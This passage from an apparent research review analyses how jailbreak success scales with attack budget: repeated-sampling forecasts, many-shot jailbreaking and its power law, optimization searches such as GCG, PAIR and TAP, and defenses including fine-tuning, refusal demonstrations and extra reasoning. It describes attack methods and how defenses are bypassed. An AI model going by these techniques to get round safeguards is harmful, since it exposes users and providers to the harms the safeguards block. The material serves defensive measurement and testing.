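They blame the single Beta distribution, which could not describe well both the requests that broke on almost every attempt and the long tail of requests that rarely broke. That is probably part of the explanation, but fitting it by the method of moments may have made things worse. This method chooses parameters to match summary statistics such as the average and variance. A few requests that break almost every time have a large effect on those statistics, while requests that break once in 100 attempts hardly affect them, even though these rare breaks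 matter most at larger budgets. SABER finds the most likely parameters using the full set of counts, which might have worked better, though it would still assume one Beta for all breakable requests.

The forecasts also seem to have a ceiling. They approach 67%, 22% and 15% without reaching them, which would happen if the fit treated every request still unbroken after 100 attempts as immune. In that case, the predicted ASR could not exceed the ASR already measured, whatever the budget.

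A simple calculation can check whether that assumption is reasonable. Let p be the probability that an attempt on a given request succeeds. Over n attempts per request, the expected number of requests with exactly one success is the sum of n·p·(1−p)^(n−1) over all requests. The expected number that break for the first time on the next attempt is the sum of p·(1−p)^n. When the probabilities are small, the second sum is about the first divided by n. So the number of requests with exactly one success, divided by n, estimates how many new requests will break with one more attempt on each.

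On Gemma, the attack broke 15 requests, with a median of one success each, so at least eight broke exactly once. Based on those eight, one more attempt on every request should break at least 0.08 new ones on average, or about one every dozen rounds. If the remaining 85 requests were immune, it would break none. The estimate is rough because it rests on so few successes, but it makes immunity for all 85 unlikely. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the run with a different random seed and on different hardware, the attack succeeded about as often per attempt but broke only eight requests, so which requests count as "never broken" depends partly on luck.

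A test set with many unbroken requests may not show which forecasting method is better. In Biroli's smaller test on 200 HarmBench requests, 135 never broke in 1,950 attempts when both judges had to agree. Every method predicted the unbroken share to within about 10%, because most requests stayed unbroken whichever formula he used.

### Rare behavior across a whole deployment

A developer may also want to know how often a model will misbehave across millions of users, most of whom are not attacking it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Their budget is the total number of different queries that a deployed model receives, rather than the number of attempts on each one.

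They estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with a particular unwanted behavior. When that behavior is producing a specific piece of text, they can compute the probability directly from the model's output probabilities, even when it is far too small to observe by sampling. For the queries with the highest probabilities, the researchers transform each probability p to −log(−log p), plot it against the logarithm of the share of queries above that value, and fit a straight line. Extending the line to a share of one in a million gives an estimate of the highest elicitation probability among a million queries.

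They used this method to predict behaviors such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and taking power-seeking actions at up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. This extrapolates much further than SABER does, but it concerns the opposite end of the distribution. Forecasts for repeated attacks at large budgets depend on the hardest requests, whose success probabilities are close to zero, while the worst outcome in a deployment depends on the easiest queries, which a test can measure more accurately.

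The forecast still depends on deployment queries resembling those in the test. That may be a reasonable assumption for ordinary users, whose questions change slowly, but someone who searches for harmful queries does not draw them at random from the same distribution.

### The attacker has to keep using the same method

Every forecast of repeated attacks extends the results of one attack, so it applies only to an attacker who keeps using that attack on the same kind of requests. The SABER paper acknowledges this by describing its fitted parameters as properties of the chosen requests and of the attacker, target and judge together.

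Even changing an attack's settings can make a forecast useless. When Biroli doubled the noise strength in his attack on Qwen2.5-3B, the typical success rate per attempt rose from 0.1% to 4.5%. A forecast based on the weaker noise would have greatly underestimated an attacker who adjusted this setting.

Changing the attack altogether can have a larger effect. Zhang and colleagues also tested the usual Best-of-N character changes against Llama-3.1-8B with SAGE, and 100 attempts broke 3 of the 100 requests. If the chance of success on each request stays the same from one attempt to the next, ten times as many attempts can raise the ASR at most tenfold. Going by that result, an attacker using character changes would need at least 2,200 attempts per request to match the 67% ASR that the code-completion disguise reached with 100.

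## Many-shot attacks: success against the number of examples

A many-shot attack puts its whole budget into one prompt, which holds dozens or hundreds of shots (invented dialogues in which an assistant complies) followed by the real request. An attack with 256 shots has a budget of one if the budget is counted in attempts.

Retrying a request gives an attacker more draws at the same per-prompt success probability p, while adding shots changes the input and therefore p. An attacker can also do both. If 64 shots raise p on some request from 0.01% to 2%, ten tries at 64 shots succeed with probability 18%, compared with 0.1% for ten tries without examples.

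### Why examples change the answer

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt without any change to their parameters, an ability called in-context learning. For example, a model shown several English words, each followed by its French translation, will usually translate the next word. A many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of an assistant answering every request, so that the model will continue the pattern.

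Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, treat this as an accumulation of evidence. (They are not the group that attacked SAGE.) In their account, a model has a safe mode and a harmful mode, and safety training makes the starting probability λ of the harmful mode small. Each harmful example fits the harmful mode better than the safe one, which shifts the odds. If every example adds the same amount of evidence w, then after n examples

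log-odds of the harmful mode = log(λ/(1 − λ)) + n·w.

Suppose λ is one in 10,000 and w is 0.5. The probability of the harmful mode is 1.5% after 10 examples, 69% after 20 and 99.7% after 30. The curve is S-shaped, and a tester who stopped at 10 examples would see very little of the rise.

Their measurements fit the general idea better than they fit the simple formula. On GPT-5.4, text attacks succeeded 10.8% of the time with no examples, 29.2% with four, 35.7% with eight and 46.9% with twelve. The log-odds of success rose by 1.2 over the first four examples and by only 0.8 over the next eight, so the examples did not add equal evidence. A fuller version of the model allows for overlap between similar examples, but four points per curve are too few to test it.

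Some evidence also comes from inside the models. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, placed between 1 and 16 harmful examples before a fixed request to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. As the number of examples grew, the internal representation of the request moved steadily away from those of harmful requests and toward those of harmless ones.

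### The measurements on Claude 2.0

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) extended the attack to hundreds of shots, mostly against the now-obsolete Claude 2.0. A model with no safety training generated the examples. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses for four kinds of request.

| Shots | Violence or hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
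|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

Anil and colleagues say that the attack on Claude 2.0 fails completely with 5 shots and works consistently with 256. "Consistently" is a little strong for the dangerous requests, but it fits the results on yes/no questions about traits such as psychopathy, where all five models they tested gave the bad answer nearly every time with enough shots. On the dangerous requests, they saw no plateau in the success rate with prompts of up to nearly 70,000 tokens.

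Unlike ASR@k, this kind of curve can go down, because each point comes from a new prompt and a request that succeeds at 64 shots may fail at 128. The curve for violence drops between 8 and 16 shots, probably by a single request, since the percentages are all multiples of 1/256. An attacker who can use 205 shots can also use fewer, so the ASR for a given budget is at least the highest point up to that budget.

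The number of shots also doesn't reflect their content. Examples from several other harm categories still worked when the target request was about deception, but examples about discrimination alone did not. An attacker therefore needs varied examples, but they don't have to be closely related to the target request.

A separate part of the team used its own code to repeat the experiment on HarmBench. With 128 shots, the ASR on Claude 2.0 was 31%, while PAIR, the best attack on that model in HarmBench's own results, had reached 2%. Anthropic mentions in its announcement of the research, *Many-shot jailbreaking*, that it had already put some mitigations in place, so even in 2024 these figures may not have described what users could do.

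### The shot law

Anil and colleagues found that one formula described the results on all their tasks:

−E[log P(harmful response)] = C·n^(−α) + K.

P is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful response after n shots, and E is the average over requests. Lower values mean a more effective attack.

- C sets the height of the curve. At one shot, the right-hand side is C + K. The paper describes the intercept as measuring the chance of harm with no examples, but the formula is undefined at n = 0.
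- α is the exponent, or how fast the model learns from the examples. With α = 0.3, ten times as many shots roughly halve the first term.
- K is the floor that the curve approaches as n grows. If K is zero, the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes.

Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation of the power law for retries does not apply to many-shot attacks, because it averages over requests with fixed p, and here p changes with n. Anil and colleagues offer a toy model in which one component of the network averages information from all the examples. The random error in an average of n items has a variance proportional to 1/n, so in the model the chance of success approaches its limit as a power law with exponent 1. They did not test whether real models work this way. They did find similar power laws on harmless tasks such as trivia and logic questions, which suggests that the attack relies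 on ordinary in-context learning. If so, the attack may be hard to prevent without damaging a useful ability.

Log-probabilities are useful because they can change while the measured ASR is still zero. Suppose the chance of a harmful answer rises from one in a billion to one in a million as the attacker adds shots. A few hundred samples would almost certainly contain no success at either point, but −log P falls from 20.7 to 13.8.

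However, an average log-probability cannot be converted directly into an ASR. If two requests each have a 0.1% chance of a harmful answer, the average of −log P is 6.9. If instead one request has a 90% chance and the other has a one-in-a-million chance, the average is almost the same (7.0), but the expected ASR is 45% instead of 0.1%.

A further problem with long answers is that P is the probability of one exact text. The values of −log P for the dangerous requests were in the hundreds, and 400 corresponds to a probability of about 10^(−174). Yet at 64 shots Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers to between 14% and 37% of those requests, because any harmful wording counts toward the ASR. Even a model that always complied would have a positive K on long answers, since it could word them in many ways, so a positive K alone is not evidence of safety.

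Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger exponents on many tasks, so they needed fewer shots to reach a given probability. On a mathematics test and a test of truthfulness, however, an older family of models fitted a version of the law with the same exponent at every size. Size is also a poor guide to vulnerability when comparing models from different developers and years. Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3, with no added defense, had an ASR of 12.1% at 256 shots, while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B reached 63.5%.

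### What C, α and K imply about a defense

If K is zero, the number of shots needed to bring the average down to a target L is

n = (C/L)^(1/α).

With α = 0.3, doubling C multiplies the number of shots needed to reach the target by 2^(1/0.3), or about ten. That is a large gain, but an attacker who can fit in ten times as many shots cancels it. Reducing α means that each further step toward the target takes more shots, and if K is raised above L, no number of shots is enough to reach it.

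The table compares three hypothetical defenses with an undefended model. It gives the geometric mean probability of a harmful one-word answer, which is e raised to minus the average of −log P.

| Shots | Undefended (C = 5, α = 0.3, K = 0) | C doubled | α halved | Floor added (C = 3.5, K = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.005% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 8% | 0.7% | 3% | 4% |
| 100 | 28% | 8% | 8% | 9% |
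| 1,000 | 53% | 28% | 17% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 73% | 53% | 28% | 18% |

At 100 shots, the three defenses look about equally good. Doubling C looks best by far at ten shots but is the worst at 10,000. With the floor, the probability never gets above 22%. A test at a single number of shots would miss how the ranking changes, which is the main reason to fit the curve.

The protection from a lower starting probability of harm also depends on which law is right. In the evidence model, lowering that probability from one in 10,000 to one in 100 million doubles the initial log-odds against harm, so the attacker needs about 37 examples instead of 18 to make the harmful mode as likely as not. Under the power law, doubling C multiplies the number of examples needed by ten.

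Existing data do not settle whether a Bayesian law or a power law better describes these curves. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, using small models trained on artificial data. Both laws fitted the full curves about equally well. When the researchers fitted only the first 5% of each curve and predicted the rest, the Bayesian law's error was 4.9% of the average value and the power law's was 6.2%. This slightly favors the Bayesian law, but only on toy models.

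### Fine-tuning against the attack

Anil and colleagues tracked the curve during training. Ordinary safety training, on example answers or by reinforcement learning, raised the intercept but did not reduce the exponent. (A figure caption in the paper contradicts the text by saying the intercept decreases.) Training on many-shot attacks paired with harmless answers had the same result. The chance of harm with few examples fell, but further examples raised it about as fast as before. They saw no significant change in K either.

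Arora and colleagues compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the version trained as an assistant. They similarly concluded that alignment had lowered the starting probability of harmful behavior, but that the model could still learn that behavior from examples.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, got a different result, although Panickssery was also a co-author of the earlier paper.

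| | Anil and colleagues | Ackerman and Panickssery |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 2.0 family | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Shots in training attacks | 1 to 10 | 8 to 49 for harmful questions, 8 to 65 for insults |
| Shots in test attacks | Up to 30 | Up to 48 |
| Effect on the curve | Higher intercept, similar exponent | Flatter slope, in some cases none |

Their fine-tuning used about 4,000 examples, including normal conversations. In half of the attacks, they replaced the labels that mark the user's and assistant's turns with invented ones. This prepared the model for attackers who get around input sanitization, a defense in which the provider strips the real labels from a user's text. On four test sets, the share of answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged inappropriate at the largest number of shots fell from 21–96% to 0–4%. The model still learned a harmless number task from examples as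 well as before.

Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the flatter slope to the invented labels, and say the model did not generalize beyond its training set without them. The labels may be part of the reason, but the range of shots seems at least as important. Anil and colleagues trained on up to 10 shots and tested on up to 30, so they were measuring whether the protection extended to longer attacks. Ackerman and Panickssery tested almost entirely within the range they had trained on, so their results don't rule out a model that refuses after 48 examples but complies after 300.

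They acknowledge that the slope might change beyond 48 shots, but consider this less likely because Anil and colleagues saw no such change with hundreds of shots. This is weak support, since those longer runs used models without the new fine-tuning. They also reply that training on longer attacks might fix the problem, which is reasonable and easy to test.

On one of the four test sets, a slope remained after fine-tuning. Ackerman and Panickssery project that the attack would start working there at around 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens, which they describe as four times the model's context window (the most text it can process at once). But *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports runs of Llama 3.1 models with up to 128,000 tokens. If the projection is right, the defense fails at a quarter of the length the model supports.

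### Defenses at answer time

A provider can also add text to the prompt before the model answers. Anil and colleagues found that inserting 20 examples of refusals before a 205-shot attack reduced the ASR on deception requests only from 61% to 54%. Warning the model before and after the attack that someone might be trying to trick it reduced the ASR to 2%.

The evidence model would predict the weak effect of the refusals. Each refusal subtracts some evidence, so a fixed number of refusals moves the curve to the right by a fixed number of shots, which the attacker can add. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the model, use a defense that adds harmless examples only when a detector rates the input as uncertain, and may refuse outright when the detector rates it as very harmful. On Qwen3-VL-8B, this defense lowered the ASR of text attacks on one benchmark from 53% to 24%, with almost no loss of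 normal performance. They concede that stronger adaptive attacks remain a problem.

Chen and colleagues add one example, a harmful request followed by a refusal, after the attacker's request. The ASR stayed below 5% from 32 to 256 shots on all four models they tested. If every example carried equal weight, one refusal could not offset 256 harmful answers, so its position must matter a great deal. On Llama-3.1-8B, the ASR was 58.0% with the same refusal at the start of the prompt, 42.5% with it in the middle, and 4.2% with it at the end.

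Their explanation is that harmful examples act like a temporary round of harmful fine-tuning, and that the refusal pushes strongly the other way. The formula they derive does not fully support this. It makes the shift proportional to the average effect of the examples instead of the total, so it does not explain why 200 examples should work better than 20.

The flat curve is better evidence than the theory, but it comes from attacks that the researchers did not tune to the defense. An attacker who knew that every prompt ended with the same refusal could design the examples around it. The paper also reports the baseline inconsistently, with Llama's undefended ASR of 63.5% listed as a 32-shot result in the main table and a 64-shot result in the text. The drop is so large that this discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion.

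A developer can also let the model reason for longer before it answers. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* that more reasoning made OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini more robust to a variety of attacks. In many cases the attack success rate approached zero as reasoning increased, with important exceptions. An attack budget curve for a reasoning model therefore holds only for the amount of reasoning used in the test, which should be stated with the curve.

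### Length without harmful examples

Kim and colleagues question whether the number of examples is the right budget. They filled a 128,000-token prompt with 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful examples and found that the ASR depended mainly on the length of the text. Harmless questions and answers worked at least as well as harmful ones on Llama models, and even meaningless filler text was effective. The attack in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, which also relies on harmless text, works best with the harmful request at the beginning.

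When the prompt began with an instruction encouraging the model to misbehave, their ASR peaked between 512 and 1,024 tokens, fell, and rose again near the maximum length. A power law of the kind Anil and colleagues fitted cannot produce this shape.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this. Kim and colleagues measured ASR on 50 requests, whereas the power law describes average log-probabilities. Kim and colleagues also took their examples from public datasets, which the models may have seen in training, and part of the early peak may come from the added instruction. Still, meaningless text is not evidence that an assistant should comply, so length itself seems to have an effect, at least on these models. A many-shot curve combines this effect with the effect of learning from the examples. Testers can separate the two by running the same request with neutral text of equal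 length.

### The context window as a cap

The context window sets a hard limit on the horizontal axis, the number of shots, whereas an attacker can retry a request for as long as the provider allows. A defense that only raises C may therefore be enough if the attack would then need more shots than fit in the window.

In Anil and colleagues' experiments, 256 shots took up about 70,000 tokens, or roughly 270 each. The 4,000-token windows common in early 2023 would have held about 15 such shots, and the ASR on Claude 2.0 at 16 shots was at most 6%. A million-token window holds about 3,700 shots, 14 times as many as fit in 70,000 tokens. When α is 0.3, doubling C makes the attacker need ten times as many shots, so the larger window more than cancels that protection. Developers could keep windows short, but long windows are useful for ordinary work.

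The attacker can also stay within the cap on shots by combining attacks. In the table of invented defenses, the undefended model reaches 28% at 100 shots, and the model with C doubled reaches it at 1,000. If the window holds 500 shots, doubling C keeps the attacker below 28%. But if adding a second jailbreak to every example halves C, returning it to its original value, the attacker needs only 100 shots to reach 28%.

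Anil and colleagues found that adding a phrase that starts the answer in a compliant tone raised the chance of a harmful response at every length they tested. On HarmBench, combining many-shot prompts with other jailbreaks raised the ASR from 31% to around 40%. Changing the labels on the dialogue turns lowered the intercept without much effect on the slope, so a filter that looks for the usual labels could push attackers toward a more effective format.

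Combinations do not always help this much. A GCG suffix greatly increased the chance of a harmful response when the prompt contained no examples, but had a much smaller effect in long prompts, possibly because the researchers had optimized it for a different position in the text. A developer who relies on the cap therefore needs to test combined attacks at the full window length, and again whenever the window grows.

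## Optimization attacks: success against search compute

An optimization attack searches for a prompt that works, using the results of each step to choose the next. In repeated sampling, every attempt at a given request has the same chance of success, but in a search, later attempts may be far better than the first, or the search may get stuck early. The curve therefore depends on how well the search uses earlier results as well as on how hard the requests are.

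### The search loop

In each round, the attacker proposes candidate prompts, scores them, selects some to keep, and updates whatever will produce the next candidates.

| Method | Propose | Score | Select | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search (GCG) | Change one token of the suffix in many ways | Loss computed from the target's output probabilities | Lowest loss | Winner becomes the next starting suffix |
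| Model-written refinement (PAIR) | Attacker model rewrites the request | Judge rates the target's answer | Usually keep the whole history | Attacker model reads the refusal and the rating |
| Evolutionary search | A model mutates earlier attacks | A second model grades the response | Keep good and varied candidates | Survivors become the next parents |
| Reinforcement learning | Attacker model writes several attacks per goal | Judge rates each answer | Drop near-duplicates | Training changes the attacker model |

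GCG uses most of its compute to test candidates, while PAIR divides its compute between writing attacks, answering them and judging the answers. An evolutionary search works much like PAIR but pursues many lines of attack at once. The version in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) grades responses from 0 to 10 and runs a fixed number of trials against the target for each test case.

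An attacker trained with reinforcement learning uses most of its compute during training, before the attack that appears on the curve. In each round of the method in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026), the attacker model writes K attacks for each of G goals, sends all G × K to the target, and trains once on a selection of the results. What it learns from one goal can help with others, whereas standard GCG starts again for each request.

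This kind of training can progress slowly at first and then speed up suddenly. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) describes a version that tries a group of 16 attacks for each goal, then makes the successful ones more likely and the failed ones less likely. If all 16 fail, the attacker can't learn from comparing them. When each attack has a 0.1% chance of success, only 1.6% of groups contain a success, but at 5% more than half do. Nasr and colleagues tested an attacker against a defense called Data Sentinel, which at first refused everything the attacker tried, but the attacker improved dramatically within a few rounds. It improved more gradually against other defenses.

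A trained attacker's curve can also start higher because the horizontal axis excludes training, just as it excludes the work of preparing ready-made templates. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an OpenAI attacker model that can test its attacks on the target before submitting one. Its success rate rose with more testing and was higher than that of GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, at the same number of test calls.

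### Loss and success

A search needs a score that shows which of two failed attempts came closer. For jailbreaks, GCG typically uses the loss on a compliant opening such as "Sure, here is", which is the negative log of the probability that the model starts its answer that way. Here is an invented run in which the loss falls steadily.

| Step | Loss | Chance of the compliant opening |
|---|---|---|
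| 0 | 14 | 0.00008% |
| 100 | 11 | 0.002% |
| 200 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 300 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 400 | 2 | 14% |

A tester who sampled one answer per step would have about a 99% chance of seeing no compliant opening in the first 200 steps. The ASR would then stay at zero, even though the search was progressing as fast per step as it did later. If both the loss and the ASR are flat, the search has probably stalled. Publishing the loss next to the ASR lets readers tell these cases apart.

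A low loss doesn't guarantee a harmful answer, because a model can begin by agreeing and then refuse or say something useless. A search can also find ways to raise its score without getting closer to the goal. Nasr and colleagues found an attack that scored well by using repetition to exploit a known bias of language models, so its score was no evidence about the defense.

A success rate can rise during a search even if the prompts are not getting better. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* found that, for most models and attacks, optimization mainly reduced refusals and did not make compliant answers more harmful. Most optimization strategies had little effect on how well the prompts worked. Some of the rise in a search curve may therefore come from trying many times, as in Best-of-N. A random search with the same number of candidates is a useful control, since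 only the gap between the two curves is due to the optimization.

### Four attacks on one compute axis

Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, compared four kinds of attack by the FLOPs they used. The attacks were optimization-based search, prompting a model to refine its own attacks, sampling many candidates and selecting among them, and genetic search. They fitted the success scores with a saturating exponential, which in its simplest form is

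S(C) = L·(1 − e^(−kC)).

C is the compute used so far and S is the success score. L is the ceiling that the curve approaches but never passes. The rate k determines how quickly the curve approaches L, because each small unit of compute closes a share k of the remaining distance. The curve reaches half its ceiling when C is about 0.69/k.

An attack's ceiling (L) and rate (k) are separate properties. For example, a hypothetical fast attack could have L = 50% and k = 0.05 per TFLOP, while a slower one could have L = 90% and k = 0.01 per TFLOP.

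| Compute (TFLOPs) | Quick attack | Slow attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 9% |
| 50 | 46% | 35% |
| 100 | 50% | 57% |
| 500 | 50% | 89% |

Wang and colleagues found that prompt-based attacks were generally more compute-efficient than optimization-based ones. To find out why, they compared updates of both kinds from the same starting point, and the prompt-based ones made more progress. Prompt-based attacks also combined high success with high stealth. Attacks typically succeeded more easily on requests for misinformation than on other requests.

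The efficiency result agrees with the ten-step tests by Ehghaghi and colleagues. GCG's lead over PAIR in longer runs doesn't contradict it, because an attack can be inefficient at first and still reach a higher success rate eventually.

Estimating the ceiling requires a long run. When kC is small, S is close to L·k·C, so the start of the curve determines only the product of L and k. After 10 TFLOPs, an attack with a ceiling of 40% and a rate of 0.02 reaches 7.3%, and one with a ceiling of 80% and a rate of 0.01 reaches 7.6%. After 300 TFLOPs, they reach 40% and 76%. The formula also assumes, or at least allows, a ceiling below 100%, so a good fit to a short run is weak evidence that the ceiling is real.

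Even a well-measured ceiling on attack success depends on both the attack and the defense. Suppose a search gets permanently stuck in 70% of runs on a request and succeeds within 100 steps in the other 30%. A single run has a 30% chance of success however long it continues. Ten independent runs of 100 steps use no more compute than one run of 1,000 steps, but have a 97% chance of at least one success. Restarting removes most of the apparent ceiling without any change to the model.

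A stronger attacker model can also raise the ceiling. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) tested more than 500 pairs of attacker and target models and found that attack success depended on the capability gap between the two. A ceiling measured with today's attacker model may therefore underestimate the success rate that next year's could reach against the same target.

### When both sides use more compute

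In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) varied the compute used for attack and for defense. They mostly tested classifiers, such as models that label emails as spam, because a classifier's answer is either right or wrong and needs no judge. An attack succeeded if it made the model misclassify an example it had previously got right. The models came from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, and the largest had about 1,500 times as many parameters as the smallest.

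Success rose smoothly with attack compute across models and attacks. The researchers fitted straight lines to the log-odds of success,

log(ASR/(1 − ASR)) = a·log(C) + b,

which means that the odds of success grow as a power of compute. If a is 0.5, for example, a hundred times the compute multiplies the odds by ten, which raises an ASR of 1% to 9% or an ASR of 50% to 91%. At low success rates, this is a power law for the ASR, and at high ones it is a power law for the failure rate. Unlike the saturating exponential, the formula has no ceiling below 100%.

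Model size alone did not reliably protect against attacks. On film reviews, ten steps of GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million parameters.

Adversarial training, which trains a model on successful attacks against it, worked much better. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 new examples, added them to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and normal text. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the ASR from over 90% to under 20%. On the spam task, an attack using 0.0001% of a Pythia model's pretraining compute succeeded about half the time before adversarial training. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of pretraining compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. But the ASR still rose smoothly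 as the attack got longer.

To compare the two sides, they calculated how much attack compute A was needed for an ASR of 2% after a given amount of defense compute D. On logarithmic axes, the results lay roughly along lines with slope s, so

A = c·D^s.

The slope was below 1 for every model size. With a slope of 0.5, for instance, a hundred times as much adversarial training would make the attack need only ten times as much compute. If both sides double their compute, the attacker's success rate therefore rises. However, larger models took more compute to attack for the same amount of adversarial training, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues.

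The slopes are less informative about whether the attacker or the defender has enough compute to win. The defender runs adversarial training once, while A is the compute for attacking a single input, so an attacker with a thousand inputs needs a thousand times as much. A 2% chance of success is also low for an attacker who needs one particular input to work.

These results apply to attackers who add text at the end of the input, as in the training attacks. When Howe and colleagues moved the attack text to 90% of the way through, large Pythia models kept most of their robustness, and smaller ones kept less. When they moved it to the beginning, no model was reliably protected. Testing only the original attack would have shown a large improvement that another attacker could mostly avoid by moving the text.

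Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalyzed the Pythia data and found that the adversarial training compute needed to bring the attack success rate under 10% grew as model size to the power 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). A model ten times larger would need about four times as much adversarial training but ten times as much pretraining compute, so the defense would take up a smaller share of total compute. The estimate holds the attack fixed, so it doesn't show what happens if attackers also increase their compute as models grow.

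### Search against reasoning

A defender can also use more compute each time the model answers. In their tests of the now-obsolete o1-preview and o1-mini, Zaremba and colleagues plotted attack success against both the attacker's budget and the model's reasoning compute. Each plot shows reasoning compute on the horizontal axis, attacker budget on the vertical axis, and success rate as color. A vertical slice is an ordinary attack budget curve at one level of reasoning compute.

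In many of the tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked block of text that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to get a specific wrong answer, such as 42 or seven times the correct result. Depending on the attack, the budget was the number of tokens in a many-shot prompt, the number of attempts by an attacker model that learned from its failures, or the number of optimization steps. Attacks usually succeeded more often with a larger budget and less often when the target model did more reasoning. For many-shot prompts of any fixed length, the success rate approached zero as the target model's reasoning increased.

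The maps for the attacker model need more careful interpretation. Their horizontal axis shows the reasoning compute used over a whole run, which ended at the first success or after 25 attempts. A run that succeeded early would have used less compute because it was shorter. This could make low reasoning compute look more dangerous than it was. The many-shot maps avoid the problem because each attack is a single prompt.

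More reasoning did not help in several cases:

- On requests for harmful information, the attacker model succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues blame the judge, which compared the answer with the original request even when the attacker had rewritten it into something the model's policy allowed. If they are right, the flat result is partly a measurement error, but it also shows that longer reasoning can't settle what an ambiguous policy permits.
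- With very little reasoning, the model sometimes failed to carry out the attacker's instruction. Success at getting seven times the correct answer therefore rose at first as reasoning increased, before falling.
- An attack called "Think Less" persuaded the model to reason for a shorter time. It worked well on o1-mini and less well on o1-preview.
- At all but the lowest reasoning setting, the answers with the most reasoning were more likely than typical ones to be successful attacks. The model seemed to get caught in unproductive loops, so a high average amount of reasoning did not protect every answer.

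An attacker with access to the model's internals could also replace words with optimized numbers that correspond to no real text. The attack succeeded nearly every time when it used enough of these numbers and their size was not limited. Ordinary users can't do this, but the result shows that the observed protection depended on the attacker's access.

To check the automated results, forty human red-teamers attacked the model without knowing which of five reasoning levels it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, close to 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. More reasoning therefore made attacks harder, but not by an even amount from level to level.

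*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that longer reasoning also made smaller open models more robust, but consistently made them less robust if the attacker could see the reasoning. A plausible explanation is that forbidden material has more places to appear when there is more visible text. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning added the most robustness to models that were already fairly robust. Reasoning therefore seems to work better as an addition to safety training than as a replacement for it.

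### Automated attacks on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5

Franco's tests of Anthropic models in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* are a recent example of search against strong targets. An open-weight Qwen model, altered so that it would not refuse, wrote the attacks. PAIR ran up to 12 rounds in each of eight parallel streams. TAP searched three levels deep, keeping four branches and trying three rewrites of each. A fast scorer guided the search, and five models from different companies then reviewed every answer it had flagged. An answer counted as a jailbreak if at least four of them agreed. An earlier version of the study used three judges, but one of them confirmed almost every answer it reviewed.

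The flagged shares below follow from the confirmed counts and the share of flags that survived review.

| Attack | Opus 4.8, flagged | Opus 4.8, confirmed | Fable 5, flagged | Fable 5, confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 16% | 8.5% | 8% | 5.0% |
| PAIR | 49% | 7.7% | 16% | 4.7% |
| One-shot persuasion | 5% | 3.0% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

TAP and the persuasion attack covered all 7,826 requests. PAIR covered a different subset of them for each model, so its figures are less comparable. Static disguises barely worked on Opus 4.8 and did even worse on Fable 5, with a 0.04% success rate.

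PAIR was three times as effective as TAP against Opus 4.8 according to the scorer, but slightly less effective according to the panel. PAIR had become good at producing answers that the scorer flagged, and the panel rejected about 85% of them. Since PAIR stopped at the first flag, about 1,800 of its 4,346 runs against Opus 4.8 probably ended on a false success with budget unused. PAIR's confirmed rate is therefore probably too low, for the same reason that early stopping flattened the Best-of-N curves.

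Franco reports that most successes came in the first step or two and concludes that further iterations help the attacker little. Under TAP, 247 of 477 successes against Fable 5 came at the first level. (The total is higher than the 393 confirmed jailbreaks, so these counts must use a different criterion.) But TAP had only three levels. Easy requests break first in almost any attack, so even a curve that keeps rising slowly for thousands of steps can have most of its early successes in the first one. The data support a claim about three levels of search but are weak evidence about what a search of thirty levels would find.

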